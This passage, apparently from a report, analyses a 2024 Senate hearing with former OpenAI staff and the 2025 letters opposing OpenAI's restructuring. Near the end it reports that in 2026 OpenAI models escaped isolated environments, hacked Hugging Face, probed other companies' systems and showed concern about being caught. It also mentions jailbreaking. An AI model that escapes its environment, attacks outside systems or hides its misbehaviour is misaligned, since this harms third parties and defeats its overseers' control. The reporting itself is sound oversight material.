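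In July 2024 the press had reported a different kind of security failure, in which an outside hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. Executives told staff about it at a meeting in April 2023, Dataconomy reported, but did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Some employees worried that China could exploit similar weaknesses to steal the company's technology. Saunders was therefore not alone in his concern, but the breach is no evidence either way on whether hundreds of engineers could have copied GPT-4.

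Saunders said OpenAI had pioneered parts of the testing for dangerous capabilities but had repeatedly put speed ahead of rigour. According to him, the company would start telling customers that a product would ship by a certain date and only then decide how much safety work to do, "subject to office politics". He did not name a product. He could not have witnessed the best-known example, the hurried testing of GPT-4o, because he had left about three months before its launch.

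Saunders used OpenAI's o1 model to explain why rigour mattered. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had unveiled o1 the week before the hearing and promoted it as able to reason at the level of doctoral students. Saunders said that o1 was the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He warned that hasty testers might miss such a capability. He had left OpenAI seven months earlier, so he was presumably relying on what the company had published about o1. If so, the example is awkward for him, because the company's testers had found the capability.

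He said that someone could plausibly build AGI "in as little as three years", and cited the pace of progress as evidence. He had spent years of his school days training for an international computer science competition, and he said that OpenAI's systems had just gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal. At the end of the hearing, he estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, although he said it would probably take longer. He added that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. This is a first-hand claim that colleagues could confirm. It does not make the forecast correct, but it suggests that OpenAI's staff took the possibility seriously while the company was setting its release dates.

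Saunders also described the end of the Superalignment team, whose members, he said, "had to figure it out as we went along". He told the senators that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Leike had made this complaint, but Sutskever had not. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the departures from OpenAI's safety work were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

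### Toner on what the companies expect

Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, focused on AGI, the subject on which she thought discussion inside the companies differed most from discussion among policymakers. She wrote that people in Washington tended to treat AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while the companies' scientists and engineers saw it as an entirely serious goal. Many of them thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She based this account on her time on OpenAI's board, her research at CSET and her many contacts in the industry.

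She added that the people who expected to build this technology also thought it could be extremely dangerous. She quoted public remarks by Dario Amodei, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent, and by Altman, who had said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Toner could add from experience that the staff were sincere about the danger.

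Others were already shortening Toner's range of dates when they repeated it. Blumenthal said in his opening remarks that the latest prediction was one to three years, but Toner attributed that view to a minority.

She began her case against self-regulation by saying that there was no agreed way to measure how close a system was to AGI or what risks it posed, and that the methods for making systems safe were "bandaids" that would probably fail as the systems became more capable. Meanwhile, the companies needed billions of dollars and scarce talent, and they could get both only by appearing to lead the field. This gave them a strong reason to move fast, and they had no clear standard for how much testing was enough. In some companies, she wrote, the launch date therefore determined how much safety work got done, and she asked senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way.

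The companies often argued that it was too early to regulate because the science was immature. Toner replied that this had not stopped them from building more powerful systems and releasing them to hundreds of millions of people. If nobody knows how to make the technology safe, she argued, that is a reason to be cautious about building it as well as regulating it.

This is a good answer to the companies, but it leaves a problem for Toner's own call for Congress to require audits of some AI systems, because auditors need something reliable to measure. Lofgren and Eshoo had raised the same difficulty when they opposed SB 1047. Toner proposed funding the science of measurement at the same time, and argued that auditors could meanwhile check whether companies were telling the truth about what they did.

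Toner also rejected the argument that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. She said the Chinese government was already regulating AI heavily, and that Chinese companies were struggling with a weak economy and American limits on chip exports. This judgement drew on her research at CSET rather than her time on OpenAI's board.

### Mitchell and Harris on incentives at Google and Meta

In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) traced her concern to 2015, when she was at Microsoft. She showed an AI system photographs of a huge explosion at an oil depot that had injured dozens of people, and the system commented on how great it was. Its training data had been mostly cheerful. She concluded that developers were overlooking the connection between what they fed into a system and what it might do to people.

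She said that promotions and pay rises at Google depended on launching things, and that thinking ahead about harm did not count as a launch. She and her colleagues therefore invented "model cards", which staff could launch and get credit for. These short documents set out what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. She told Blumenthal that companies kept responsible AI teams partly so that they could tell senators about them, and usually left those teams out of the important decisions.

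In her written testimony, she listed four gaps in the industry's work: little research on how training data affects a model's behaviour, little rigorous measurement of data and systems, little foresight before development begins, and too little transparency afterwards. She compared building a model to baking without a recipe, because developers could not say what each ingredient did. In her view, knowing more about the data would help with both today's harms and the catastrophic risks that worried Saunders. If a dataset contains instructions for making bombs, developers should expect a model trained on it to be able to produce them.

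Mitchell disagreed with Saunders and Toner about AGI. She said she did not know what it meant for an AI system to have human-level intelligence, and suspected that pursuing it was a mistake. She preferred systems built for specific tasks, because they would be easier to test and control.

Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, called voluntary self-regulation "a myth". His main example came from 2018, when Facebook decided to show people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok took over the market for viral videos, and by 2024 Facebook was trying to win it back with the same kind of video. Harris worked at Facebook when it made the change, but he used this social media example as an analogy for AI. It supports his point that a responsible company can lose business to a less responsible one, but it does not show that any company broke a promise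 about AI.

Harris said that neither of his old teams at Meta still existed and that safety teams had shrunk across the industry. When Blumenthal asked whether that was true of every company, Harris cited a report by the campaign group Free Press and named TikTok as an exception, saying it had been hiring people the others let go. He also described a saying he knew from at least two of the largest companies, in which regulators are a bear that chases the tech companies and eats the slowest runner, so a company only has to do better on safety than its worst rival.

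Harris's warning about lobbyists came from his work in California after he left Meta. He said that companies called for regulation in public while their lobbyists asked legislators at the last minute to change "shall" to "may", which would turn a duty into a suggestion. He gave no example of a bill changed in this way.

### What the senators pressed and what they let pass

Seven senators asked questions in five-minute rounds. Most asked about policy. Dick Durbin asked whether the government had enough expertise to regulate AI, and John Kennedy pressed Harris to explain what a licence would achieve. Amy Klobuchar asked about journalism and election deepfakes, Alex Padilla about the testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had just made with the US AI Safety Institute, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and about systems that act on their own. Only Blumenthal and Hawley asked much about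 what had happened inside OpenAI.

Blumenthal asked Toner what she had in mind when she wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She gave two examples. One was the India test, in which she said Microsoft reached tens of thousands of users without the deployment safety board's approval. The other, from after she had left the board, was the launch of GPT-4o, which OpenAI timed for the day before a Google event. That launch had led people inside OpenAI to complain that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments. Toner introduced both examples as matters of public reporting, so the senators did not learn how much she had known about the India test as a board member.

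Hawley came closer to drawing out new information. He quoted Toner's remark from earlier that year that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and asked her to elaborate. She said she would, as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. She identified the deployment safety board as one of the processes she had meant, but did not say what Altman had told the directors about it or when, and Hawley did not ask again.

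He then read part of Altman's testimony from May 2023. Altman had told the senators that before releasing any new system OpenAI tested it extensively, brought in outside experts for detailed reviews and independent audits, and put robust monitoring in place. He asked whether this was accurate, and Toner answered that "it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way". She said the important questions were how much was enough, who decided that, and what incentives they had. A safety team, she said, might help design a product from the start, or might receive it a couple of weeks before launch with instructions to do its best.

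This was the most valuable exchange of the hearing. In August, Warren and Trahan had written to Altman about a "discrepancy between your public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024). Toner had good reason to agree with them and was under oath, yet she would not call Altman's description false. She told the senators that such a description could be accurate but give them very little information. Altman had said that extensive testing came before the release of "any new system", but neither Toner nor Hawley compared this claim with the India release, which Toner had mentioned a few minutes earlier. OpenAI could have replied that Microsoft made that release, and Toner's view of that defence would have been useful.

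When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she again declined to give a simple answer. She said she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions about its own progress were right, and was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong.

Blumenthal read some of Leike's resignation posts to the panel and asked whether the witnesses agreed. Saunders, whom Leike had managed for much of his time at OpenAI, said the company was not ready for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out unprecedented cyberattacks. He pointed out that users could still get every existing system to give forbidden advice, a practice known as jailbreaking.

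Saunders told a Senate subcommittee under oath that hundreds of people could have stolen one of the world's most advanced AI models. No senator asked him how or when they could have done so, or whether the company knew about the vulnerabilities. A few minutes of questions, or a request for a private briefing, might have produced details that investigators could check.

Harris said that Runway ML had recently taken down an image generator trained on thousands of images of child sexual abuse, perhaps because he had contacted the company, but that Hugging Face still hosted other versions of the model. Mitchell, who worked at Hugging Face, said she had not known. Blumenthal did not pursue the matter and soon moved on to a general question about open source.

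The witnesses attached and cited only material that was already public, and filed no internal company documents. Saunders's only attachment was the Right to Warn letter. Toner and Mitchell cited published research and public statements. Harris attached ten items, the most of any witness, including newspaper articles, reports by campaign groups and researchers, and a collection of quotations from chief executives calling for regulation. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), the official page for the hearing, lists the four statements but no written answers to further questions.

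### What the witnesses recommended

Toner proposed six "building blocks", which she thought would be useful however fast AI advanced:

- Developers of high-stakes systems should have to disclose information about their training data, tests, risk management, internal use of models and real-world incidents, and their arguments that a system is safe.
- The government should fund research into measuring AI and making it safe.
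- Congress should support independent auditing, for example by requiring audits of some systems and setting up a federal authority to license the auditors.
- Employees of AI companies should have clear legal channels for safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover.
- Federal agencies should be able to hire technical experts more quickly.
- The law should make clear who is liable when AI causes harm.

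She also wanted Congress to prepare stronger forms of oversight that it could bring in as systems became more capable.

Saunders asked for a clear point of contact in government for employees with concerns, and for legal protection when they used it. He wanted the law to require outside testing before and after a model's release, with the results shared. He endorsed the independent oversight body and the transparency rules in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. Asked about innovation, he supported rules that would apply only once tests showed a system had reached a dangerous level of capability. He argued that legislators should write those rules in advance, because a company that has already spent billions of dollars on a model will be very reluctant to hold it back.

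Mitchell's list of recommendations was the longest. She wanted grants for research into how data shapes a model's behaviour, protecting privacy, tracing the origin of AI-generated content and reducing AI's use of energy and water. She asked Congress to keep funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a national programme that gives researchers access to computing power. She said companies should have to document a system's foreseeable risks before deploying it and show that it treats protected groups fairly. She generally preferred rules about what a company must demonstrate to rules about how it must build its systems. She also recommended labels on AI-generated media, confidential audits, payment for people whose work companies use as training data, and a way for people harmed by AI to seek redress.

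Harris mainly asked that companies be liable for their AI products and that they embed hard-to-remove marks of origin in AI-generated content. In his answers he also asked for licensing and registration of AI systems and their makers, more money for the AI Safety Institute and better pay for government technologists. He urged senators not to exempt models whose weights anyone can download, because a company can never recall them. Mitchell was less categorical. She said openness was a matter of degree and that a company could, for example, require training or personal details before giving someone access to a model.

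Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account, identified whistleblower protections, research and training, and independent oversight as the recurring recommendations. Saunders, Toner and Mitchell all called for whistleblower protections, and Saunders and Toner repeated the Right to Warn letter's point that dangerous conduct might be legal. Mitchell added a difficulty the letter had not discussed, which is that most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a company can easily retaliate and deny it. As far as she could tell, this made existing protections "virtually meaningless", and a new law that merely extended them to AI companies might have the same weakness.

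### OpenAI's response and later evidence

OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply to the hearing. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* quotes the witnesses and Blumenthal but nobody from the company. Saunders had predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, and it had said much the same to other senators that summer. In his July letter, Kwon wrote of "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. This general assurance does not address whether engineers could have stolen GPT-4.

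OpenAI had already answered one of Saunders's claims, about the non-disparagement agreements that departing staff had to sign to keep their equity. According to Whistleblower Network News, spokesperson Hannah Wong said before the hearing that the company had removed those terms from its departure process. She did not deny that they had existed. Saunders did not mention the removal, which he and Kokotajlo had also left out of their letter on SB 1047.

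The table sorts the main claims and compares them with the other evidence.

| Claim | Kind | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 (Saunders) | First-hand | None published; untested |
| OpenAI chose release dates first and fitted safety work around them (Saunders) | First-hand, but with no product named | Disputed: OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o but admitted that the launch was stressful |
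| Departing staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose their equity (Saunders) | First-hand | Confirmed by documents; OpenAI later dropped the terms |
| Superalignment's leaders left after struggling for resources (Saunders) | First-hand in part | Supported in Leike's case; Sutskever made no such complaint |
| AGI is plausible within three years (Saunders) | Judgement | The three years end in September 2027 |
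| Staff at the leading companies take AGI seriously (Toner) | First-hand | Saunders agreed, and company leaders had made similar public statements |
| Microsoft released GPT-4 in India without approval (Toner) | Taken from public reports | Largely confirmed: Microsoft withdrew its denial, according to Warren and Trahan |
| Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes (Toner) | First-hand, but without details | The New Yorker later reported that he had not mentioned the India release to a board member |
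| Safety work does little for a career at a large tech company (Mitchell and Harris) | Partly first-hand, partly from colleagues and friends | The two accounts agree, but neither witness offered figures |
| Self-regulation does not work (Toner and Harris) | Judgement | No document could settle it |

Harris quoted the companies' own chief executives asking for regulation, and argued that these requests were the best reason not to trust the companies to regulate themselves. He warned in the same statement that the executives often did not want the particular regulation on offer. In May 2025, Altman and other executives urged a different Senate committee to take a hands-off approach, which *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) described as a notable shift for some of them. Their position made the quotations much weaker evidence for Harris's argument, but it supported his warning.

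Security at OpenAI came up again in Congress in 2026. Casar wrote that the company's answers about several incidents revealed "significant security errors", including flaws in the isolated environments where it ran its models. Those errors let models get out, whereas Saunders had described weaknesses that would have let employees take models, so his claim about GPT-4 remains untested. The incidents are more relevant to his warning that AI systems might one day carry out cyberattacks on their own and hide their misbehaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked at the time of the hearing. Blumenthal wrote that September that the models had also looked for weaknesses in other companies' systems and had shown concern about being caught. The Hugging Face break-in happened less than two years after Saunders testified, but it was far less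 serious than the catastrophe he feared.

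## Letters opposing OpenAI's restructuring, 2025

In 2025, ten former OpenAI employees signed a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company's planned change to its legal structure. Former insiders who wrote to legislators in 2024 had mostly wanted new laws, but in 2025 some of them wrote to these officials, who already had the power to act.

### OpenAI's structure and the first plan

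OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and not to "the private gain of any person". Donors gave it $130.5 million. By 2019 it needed far more for computing power and salaries, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors.

The nonprofit's board controlled this subsidiary. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, and every investor and employee had to accept that. OpenAI also capped what investors and employees could earn, with any profit above the caps going to the nonprofit. If OpenAI built AGI that produced enormous wealth, the nonprofit was supposed to receive most of it.

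OpenAI published a charter stating the principles it would follow. In its "stop-and-assist" clause, the company promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would no longer control it. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

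OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was money. Its competitors could offer investors and staff ordinary shares, while OpenAI could only offer a capped interest in a company that might put its mission first. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank.

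### Why two attorneys general could block it

The people a charity is meant to help usually can't go to court to enforce its purpose, so the law gives that job to attorneys general. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, supervises charities that hold assets in his state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Either attorney general could have asked a court to stop the restructuring.

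The attorneys general would also have lost much of their power over OpenAI's business if the plan had gone through. They supervise nonprofits, and they had authority over the business only because a nonprofit controlled it.

### The argument of "Not For Private Gain"

The letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), went to Bonta and Jennings on 17 April, and its organisers published it on 23 April. Its main author was Page Hedley, a lawyer who had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely. More than 30 people signed it, including law professors, leaders of campaign groups and three Nobel laureates (Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz).

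The signatories first argued from the wording of the articles of incorporation that OpenAI's purpose was to make sure AGI benefits everyone, and that building AGI was only one way of doing that. They quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had said in 2019 that the true mission was for AGI to go well for humanity, whoever built it. The stop-and-assist clause supports this reading, since a company whose purpose was to build AGI would be unlikely to promise to give up the effort.

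They then argued that OpenAI's leaders had designed the 2019 structure to protect this purpose from investors. Altman had told the Senate as much in May 2023, when he listed nonprofit control, profit caps and an independent board among the features that kept OpenAI focused on its mission. Under the new plan, the signatories thought that six safeguards were at risk:

1. Profit would no longer rank below the charitable purpose, because a PBC's directors have to consider shareholders' financial interests.
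2. The leaders would no longer have a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in someone else's interest) to the public that the attorneys general could enforce. Only shareholders could sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its public benefit, and shareholders would have little reason to.
3. The caps on investors' profits would reportedly go.
4. OpenAI had promised that most board members would be independent, but had not said whether this would apply to the PBC.
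5. AGI would by default belong to the PBC. Under the existing structure it belonged to the nonprofit, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft no rights to it.
6. OpenAI had not said whether the PBC would keep the stop-and-assist commitment.

The third, fourth and sixth items relied on press reports or on OpenAI's silence, and the signatories marked them as rumoured or unknown.

In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose is beyond the corporation's powers. The signatories argued that giving up control of a leading AI company was such an action, and that no price could make up for it. They compared it to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943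 to pay for other good works.

OpenAI's best reply was that it needed capital to stay at the frontier, and that control of a company that has fallen behind does little for humanity. The signatories accepted that competitiveness might help the mission indirectly. But they argued that this would justify the restructuring only if humanity were better off with OpenAI ahead than with a rival ahead, and OpenAI's recent conduct made them doubt that. In an interview for *Law experts, former employees push to stop OpenAI’s nonprofit structure change* (Jones, 2025), Hedley made the legal point more bluntly, saying that OpenAI could fix inefficiencies, but if investors disliked the mission coming first, "that's too bad".

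A harder problem for the signatories was that nonprofit control had not worked very well. The nonprofit's board used its power to remove Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. If the safeguards had also failed to prevent the lapses the signatories complained of, it is fair to ask what keeping them would achieve. The signatories answered that officials should enforce the existing commitment instead of removing it, and conceded that stopping the restructuring would not be enough.

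The signatories gave the attorneys general 13 questions to put to OpenAI, including what had changed since Altman's testimony and what part investors had played in the decision. They asked the officials to halt the plan and preserve the main safeguards. They also wanted a nonprofit board with enough independence, expertise, staff and information to challenge management, and any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision removed.

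### Who signed, and what they knew

News reports differed on how many former OpenAI employees signed the letter. The signature list has ten, as the Associated Press reported: Page Hedley, Scott Aaronson, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ryan Lowe, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. Goldman counted nine because she left out Hedley, whose name is at the top of the list, apart from the others.

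Nobody signed the 2025 letter anonymously, and no current OpenAI employee is on the list. SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General* (2025), however, reported eleven OpenAI signatories, four of them anonymous current employees. Those figures match the Right to Warn letter from June 2024, and the article also quotes that letter and names two of its Google DeepMind signatories. Hilton and Kokotajlo signed both letters. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google employee who had testified to the Senate, also signed the 2025 letter.

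The legal argument required no inside knowledge because it rested on public sources: the articles of incorporation, the charter, the 2019 announcement, Altman's testimony and *Oberly v. Kirby*. The law professors who signed were better placed than the former employees to draw legal conclusions from them.

The signatories' inside knowledge would have been more useful in the passage on OpenAI's conduct. They wrote that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing, broken its promise on computing power, lobbied against regulation it claimed to support, and pressed departing staff into severe non-disparagement agreements. They cited press reports in footnotes for all of these claims, including Vox for the one about the agreements, although Kokotajlo could have described his own. They did not mention that OpenAI had dropped those terms a year earlier.

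The signatories wrote that OpenAI had "reneged" on its pledge of computing power to the AGI safety team, a claim that goes further than the evidence. They did not mention that OpenAI had told senators in 2024 that the pledge was never meant for a single team.

Eight of the ten former employees who signed the letter had worked at OpenAI until 2023 or 2024. They could have told the attorneys general what OpenAI promised recruits about nonprofit control, or what staff thought the board could do in practice, but the letter includes almost none of this. Days earlier, twelve former employees, including five who signed the letter, had offered some of this information to a federal court in a proposed brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

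The signatories' remarks to reporters added little new information. Hedley told the Associated Press that he had watched OpenAI cut corners on safety testing in recent years, but he had left in 2018, before the company released any of the products in question. Stiennon, who left in 2020, gave his opinion that OpenAI "may one day build technology that could get us all killed". Tondwalkar, who left in 2024, drew attention to the stop-and-assist clause, which was already public.

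Still, the ten names carried some weight, because these people had joined an organisation that described itself as a charity and were now telling its regulators that it was abandoning its purpose. OpenAI's spokesperson seems to have recognised this, because the company's statement to Goldman said that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, a competitor. The group replied that none of the former OpenAI staff who had signed worked there. The statement also said that the nonprofit would be "strengthened", but did not explain how it could be stronger after losing control of the company.

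### OpenAI changes its plan

On 5 May, 18 days after the letter went out, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The subsidiary would still become a PBC, and the nonprofit would be a large shareholder. Altman confirmed in a letter to staff that OpenAI would replace the capped-profit structure with one "where everyone has stock". He wrote that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but that there were now many.

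This was a real concession, but its size was unclear. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reported that SoftBank's finance chief told investors "nothing has really changed" from the company's point of view.

Hedley and four others wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May. Hedley was the only former OpenAI employee among them. In this update, Not For Private Gain explained why "control" of a public benefit corporation might mean much less than control of the old subsidiary.

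The nonprofit's board managed the old subsidiary directly. A controlling shareholder can usually only elect a company's directors, perhaps remove them, and vote on major transactions. The PBC's directors would have to weigh profit against the mission, whoever appointed them. If the nonprofit fired them for favouring profit, their replacements would have the same legal duties and might feel bound to make the same decision. The attorneys general could supervise the nonprofit's board, but they could only make it use the powers it had. Shareholders could sue, but the group knew of no reported case in which anyone had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit since the state introduced PBCs more than a decade earlier.

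The five signatories asked for two changes. First, they wanted the PBC's certificate of incorporation (its founding legal document) to put the mission and the charter above all other interests. Second, they wanted either the nonprofit to keep powers as strong as its existing ones, including the power to fire directors and executives, or OpenAI to set up an equally strong and independent way of enforcing that duty.

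The signatories set aside the profit caps and the ownership of AGI, but said they did not mean to minimise these issues. This was sensible, because profit caps do little if nobody can enforce them. But the officials may also have inferred from it which demands they could leave unmet.

### OpenAI's letter to California, and a letter in August

On 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They were answering a separate coalition of Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders, which had petitioned Bonta on 9 April and was mainly concerned with the value of the charity's assets. The lawyers did not mention Not For Private Gain, though much of what they wrote applies to it.

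The lawyers denied that the nonprofit was converting into a for-profit company. They said the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a change of mission or a sale. This settled one question that the update of 12 May had left open for outsiders, which was whether the nonprofit could fire directors. The lawyers also told Bonta more about the financial pressure. They wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest in recent rounds because of the structure, and that those who did invest had made changes to it a condition.

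But they also confirmed the update's central point, writing that Delaware law would require the PBC's directors to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affected. They said the nonprofit's control would ensure "fidelity" to the mission but did not explain how it would change the directors' legal duties.

Parts of the letter were less careful. The lawyers complained that the petitioners had wrongly accused OpenAI of planning to end nonprofit control, although that was the announced plan when the petitioners wrote. They also suggested that critics were repeating competitors' arguments, and the newsletter Obsolete counted nearly twenty mentions of Musk. The Not For Private Gain group told Obsolete that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had received no money from one. The lawyers quoted the former employees' brief in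 Musk's case, using its praise of the 2019 structure to argue that OpenAI had restructured responsibly before, although the former employees had praised that structure in order to defend it.

In this letter, the lawyers wrote that there was "zero support" for the idea that staff backed Altman in November 2023 for financial reasons. An anonymous former employee who had signed the staff letter supporting him told a journalist at Obsolete that this was a lie. The person said employees were in the middle of selling shares at the time, with millions of dollars at stake for some, and had discussed on Slack what Altman's removal would do to the sale. The claim bears on whether the nonprofit's board could ever stand up to a workforce that owned part of the company. Bonta's office could have checked it by asking for the Slack messages, but there is no public sign that anyone raised the claim with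 Bonta.

In August more than 100 people and organisations signed another open letter, addressed to OpenAI. Encode (2025), a campaign group that helped to write the earlier letters, counted nine former OpenAI team members among the signatories. Helen Toner, the former board member who had testified to the Senate, also signed. The signatories asked the company seven questions, which covered the legal duty to the mission, the profit caps, the sale of AGI and the directors' financial interests. They also asked about the subsidiary's operating agreement, which OpenAI had never published in full. As in the letters to the attorneys general, the signatories mainly asked for information they did not have.

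### What the attorneys general accepted

Both officials let the restructuring go ahead in late October 2025. OpenAI and Bonta's office signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025) on 27 October, and Jennings published her conditions the next day. The table compares these terms with what the signatories asked for in April and May.

| Demand | Terms in October 2025 | Result |
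|---|---|---|
| Keep the nonprofit in control | It alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them, but it no longer manages the business | Partly met |
| Make the leaders' first duty the mission | The PBC's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues | Partly met |
| Rank profit and winning the race below the mission | The same rule, so only on safety and security | Partly met |
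| Let attorneys general, directors and people with a special interest enforce this duty | The attorneys general can enforce the terms and supervise the nonprofit's board; the terms give outsiders no new rights | Partly met |
| Keep the profit caps | Gone; the nonprofit gets shares and a right to more if the company grows enough | Refused |
| Keep the stop-and-assist commitment | The PBC adopts the charter as its principles, but the commitment is not in its certificate of incorporation | Partly met |
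| Give AGI to the nonprofit | No such right | Refused |
| Have a majority of directors with no financial interest in the business | Most PBC directors must be independent, as judged by the PBC's own board; two directors must sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year | Partly met |
| Give the nonprofit staff, resources and information | The PBC must supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if they disagree | Met on paper |
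| Let the nonprofit fire the PBC's directors and executives (May) | Directors only | Partly met |
| Have officials or an independent body oversee the changes | Regular meetings with senior staff, 21 days' notice of major changes, and outside experts at OpenAI's expense | Met |
| Remove directors who undermined the decision | Nothing | Refused |

Both offices received documents from OpenAI during their reviews and may well have asked most of the 13 questions. They did not publish a set of answers, so the public still does not know, for example, how the board weighed the alternatives.

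The rule on safety and security was the biggest gain. By default, directors of a public benefit corporation would have had to weigh a model's danger against the money from releasing it, but now they are barred from considering the money. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also delay or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. According to the memorandum, the committee already had this power, so the officials only preserved it through the restructuring.

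The rule's effect depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, which the published terms do not define. A September 2024 board resolution details the committee's powers, but OpenAI has not released it. The rule would clearly cover a decision to release a model, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) pointed out that it might not cover lobbying against a safety bill.

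The group also found two weaknesses in the nonprofit's control. Apart from the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the same people sat on both boards, so directors who neglected the mission at the PBC would be responsible for removing themselves. The PBC's shareholders can also remove up to a third of its board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, so investors could remove a director they considered too committed to the mission.

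The nonprofit received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Reports in January had put its stake at about $30 billion. It will also get more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In return, it gave up the profits above the caps. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the exchange was fair, because the company has published neither the caps nor the number of extra shares. The group worried that the tenfold target would give the nonprofit a reason to favour speed.

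The restructuring's opponents lost most clearly on AGI. Microsoft's rights had once excluded AGI, which left the nonprofit free not to sell it. That exclusion is gone, although Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods still ends in 2030 or when AGI is verified, whichever comes first (Fortune, 2025). Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who helped write the letters, called the change a "poignant loss" in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. His group judged the overall outcome still contrary to the mission but substantially better than OpenAI's first proposal, and the table supports that verdict.

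### How much the former employees influenced the outcome

Neither official seems to have cited the former employees. Jennings's announcement and California's memorandum do not mention them or their letters. Jennings wrote that OpenAI had changed its first plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI said it had made the decision after talking to both offices and hearing from "civic leaders", whom it did not name. Its lawyers also used that phrase to describe the coalition behind the petition of 9 April.

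The officials had started work well before the April letter. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) refers to an 18-month investigation. Jennings said she had focused from the start on the primacy of the safety mission, control by the nonprofit and fair treatment of the nonprofit. The first two were also central to the letter, so she may have already agreed with its signatories.

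Plenty of other people were pressing the same officials:

- The consumer group Public Citizen had repeatedly asked both offices to investigate OpenAI since the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023.
- Meta, which competes with OpenAI, urged Bonta in December 2024 to stop the change, as The Markup (2025) reported.
- Musk sued to block it, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, and asked Bonta for permission to sue on the state's behalf, which Bonta refused.
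- The Californian coalition had grown to more than 60 organisations by August.

The funding deadline gave OpenAI a strong reason to settle, which gave the attorneys general more leverage than any letter could. OpenAI also agreed to some terms on issues that the April letter did not raise, promising Bonta that it would keep its headquarters in California and continue to reduce risks to teenagers.

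If the letter had any influence, it was most likely over the charter. The signatories had insisted on the stop-and-assist clause, and according to the group's November statement, a lawyer in Jennings's office later called the charter "one of the key concessions". But the charter was well known, and Jennings's staff could have thought of it themselves. The letter probably helped by giving officials a clear list of what was at stake and respectable support for asking for it, but no public evidence shows that it changed the result.

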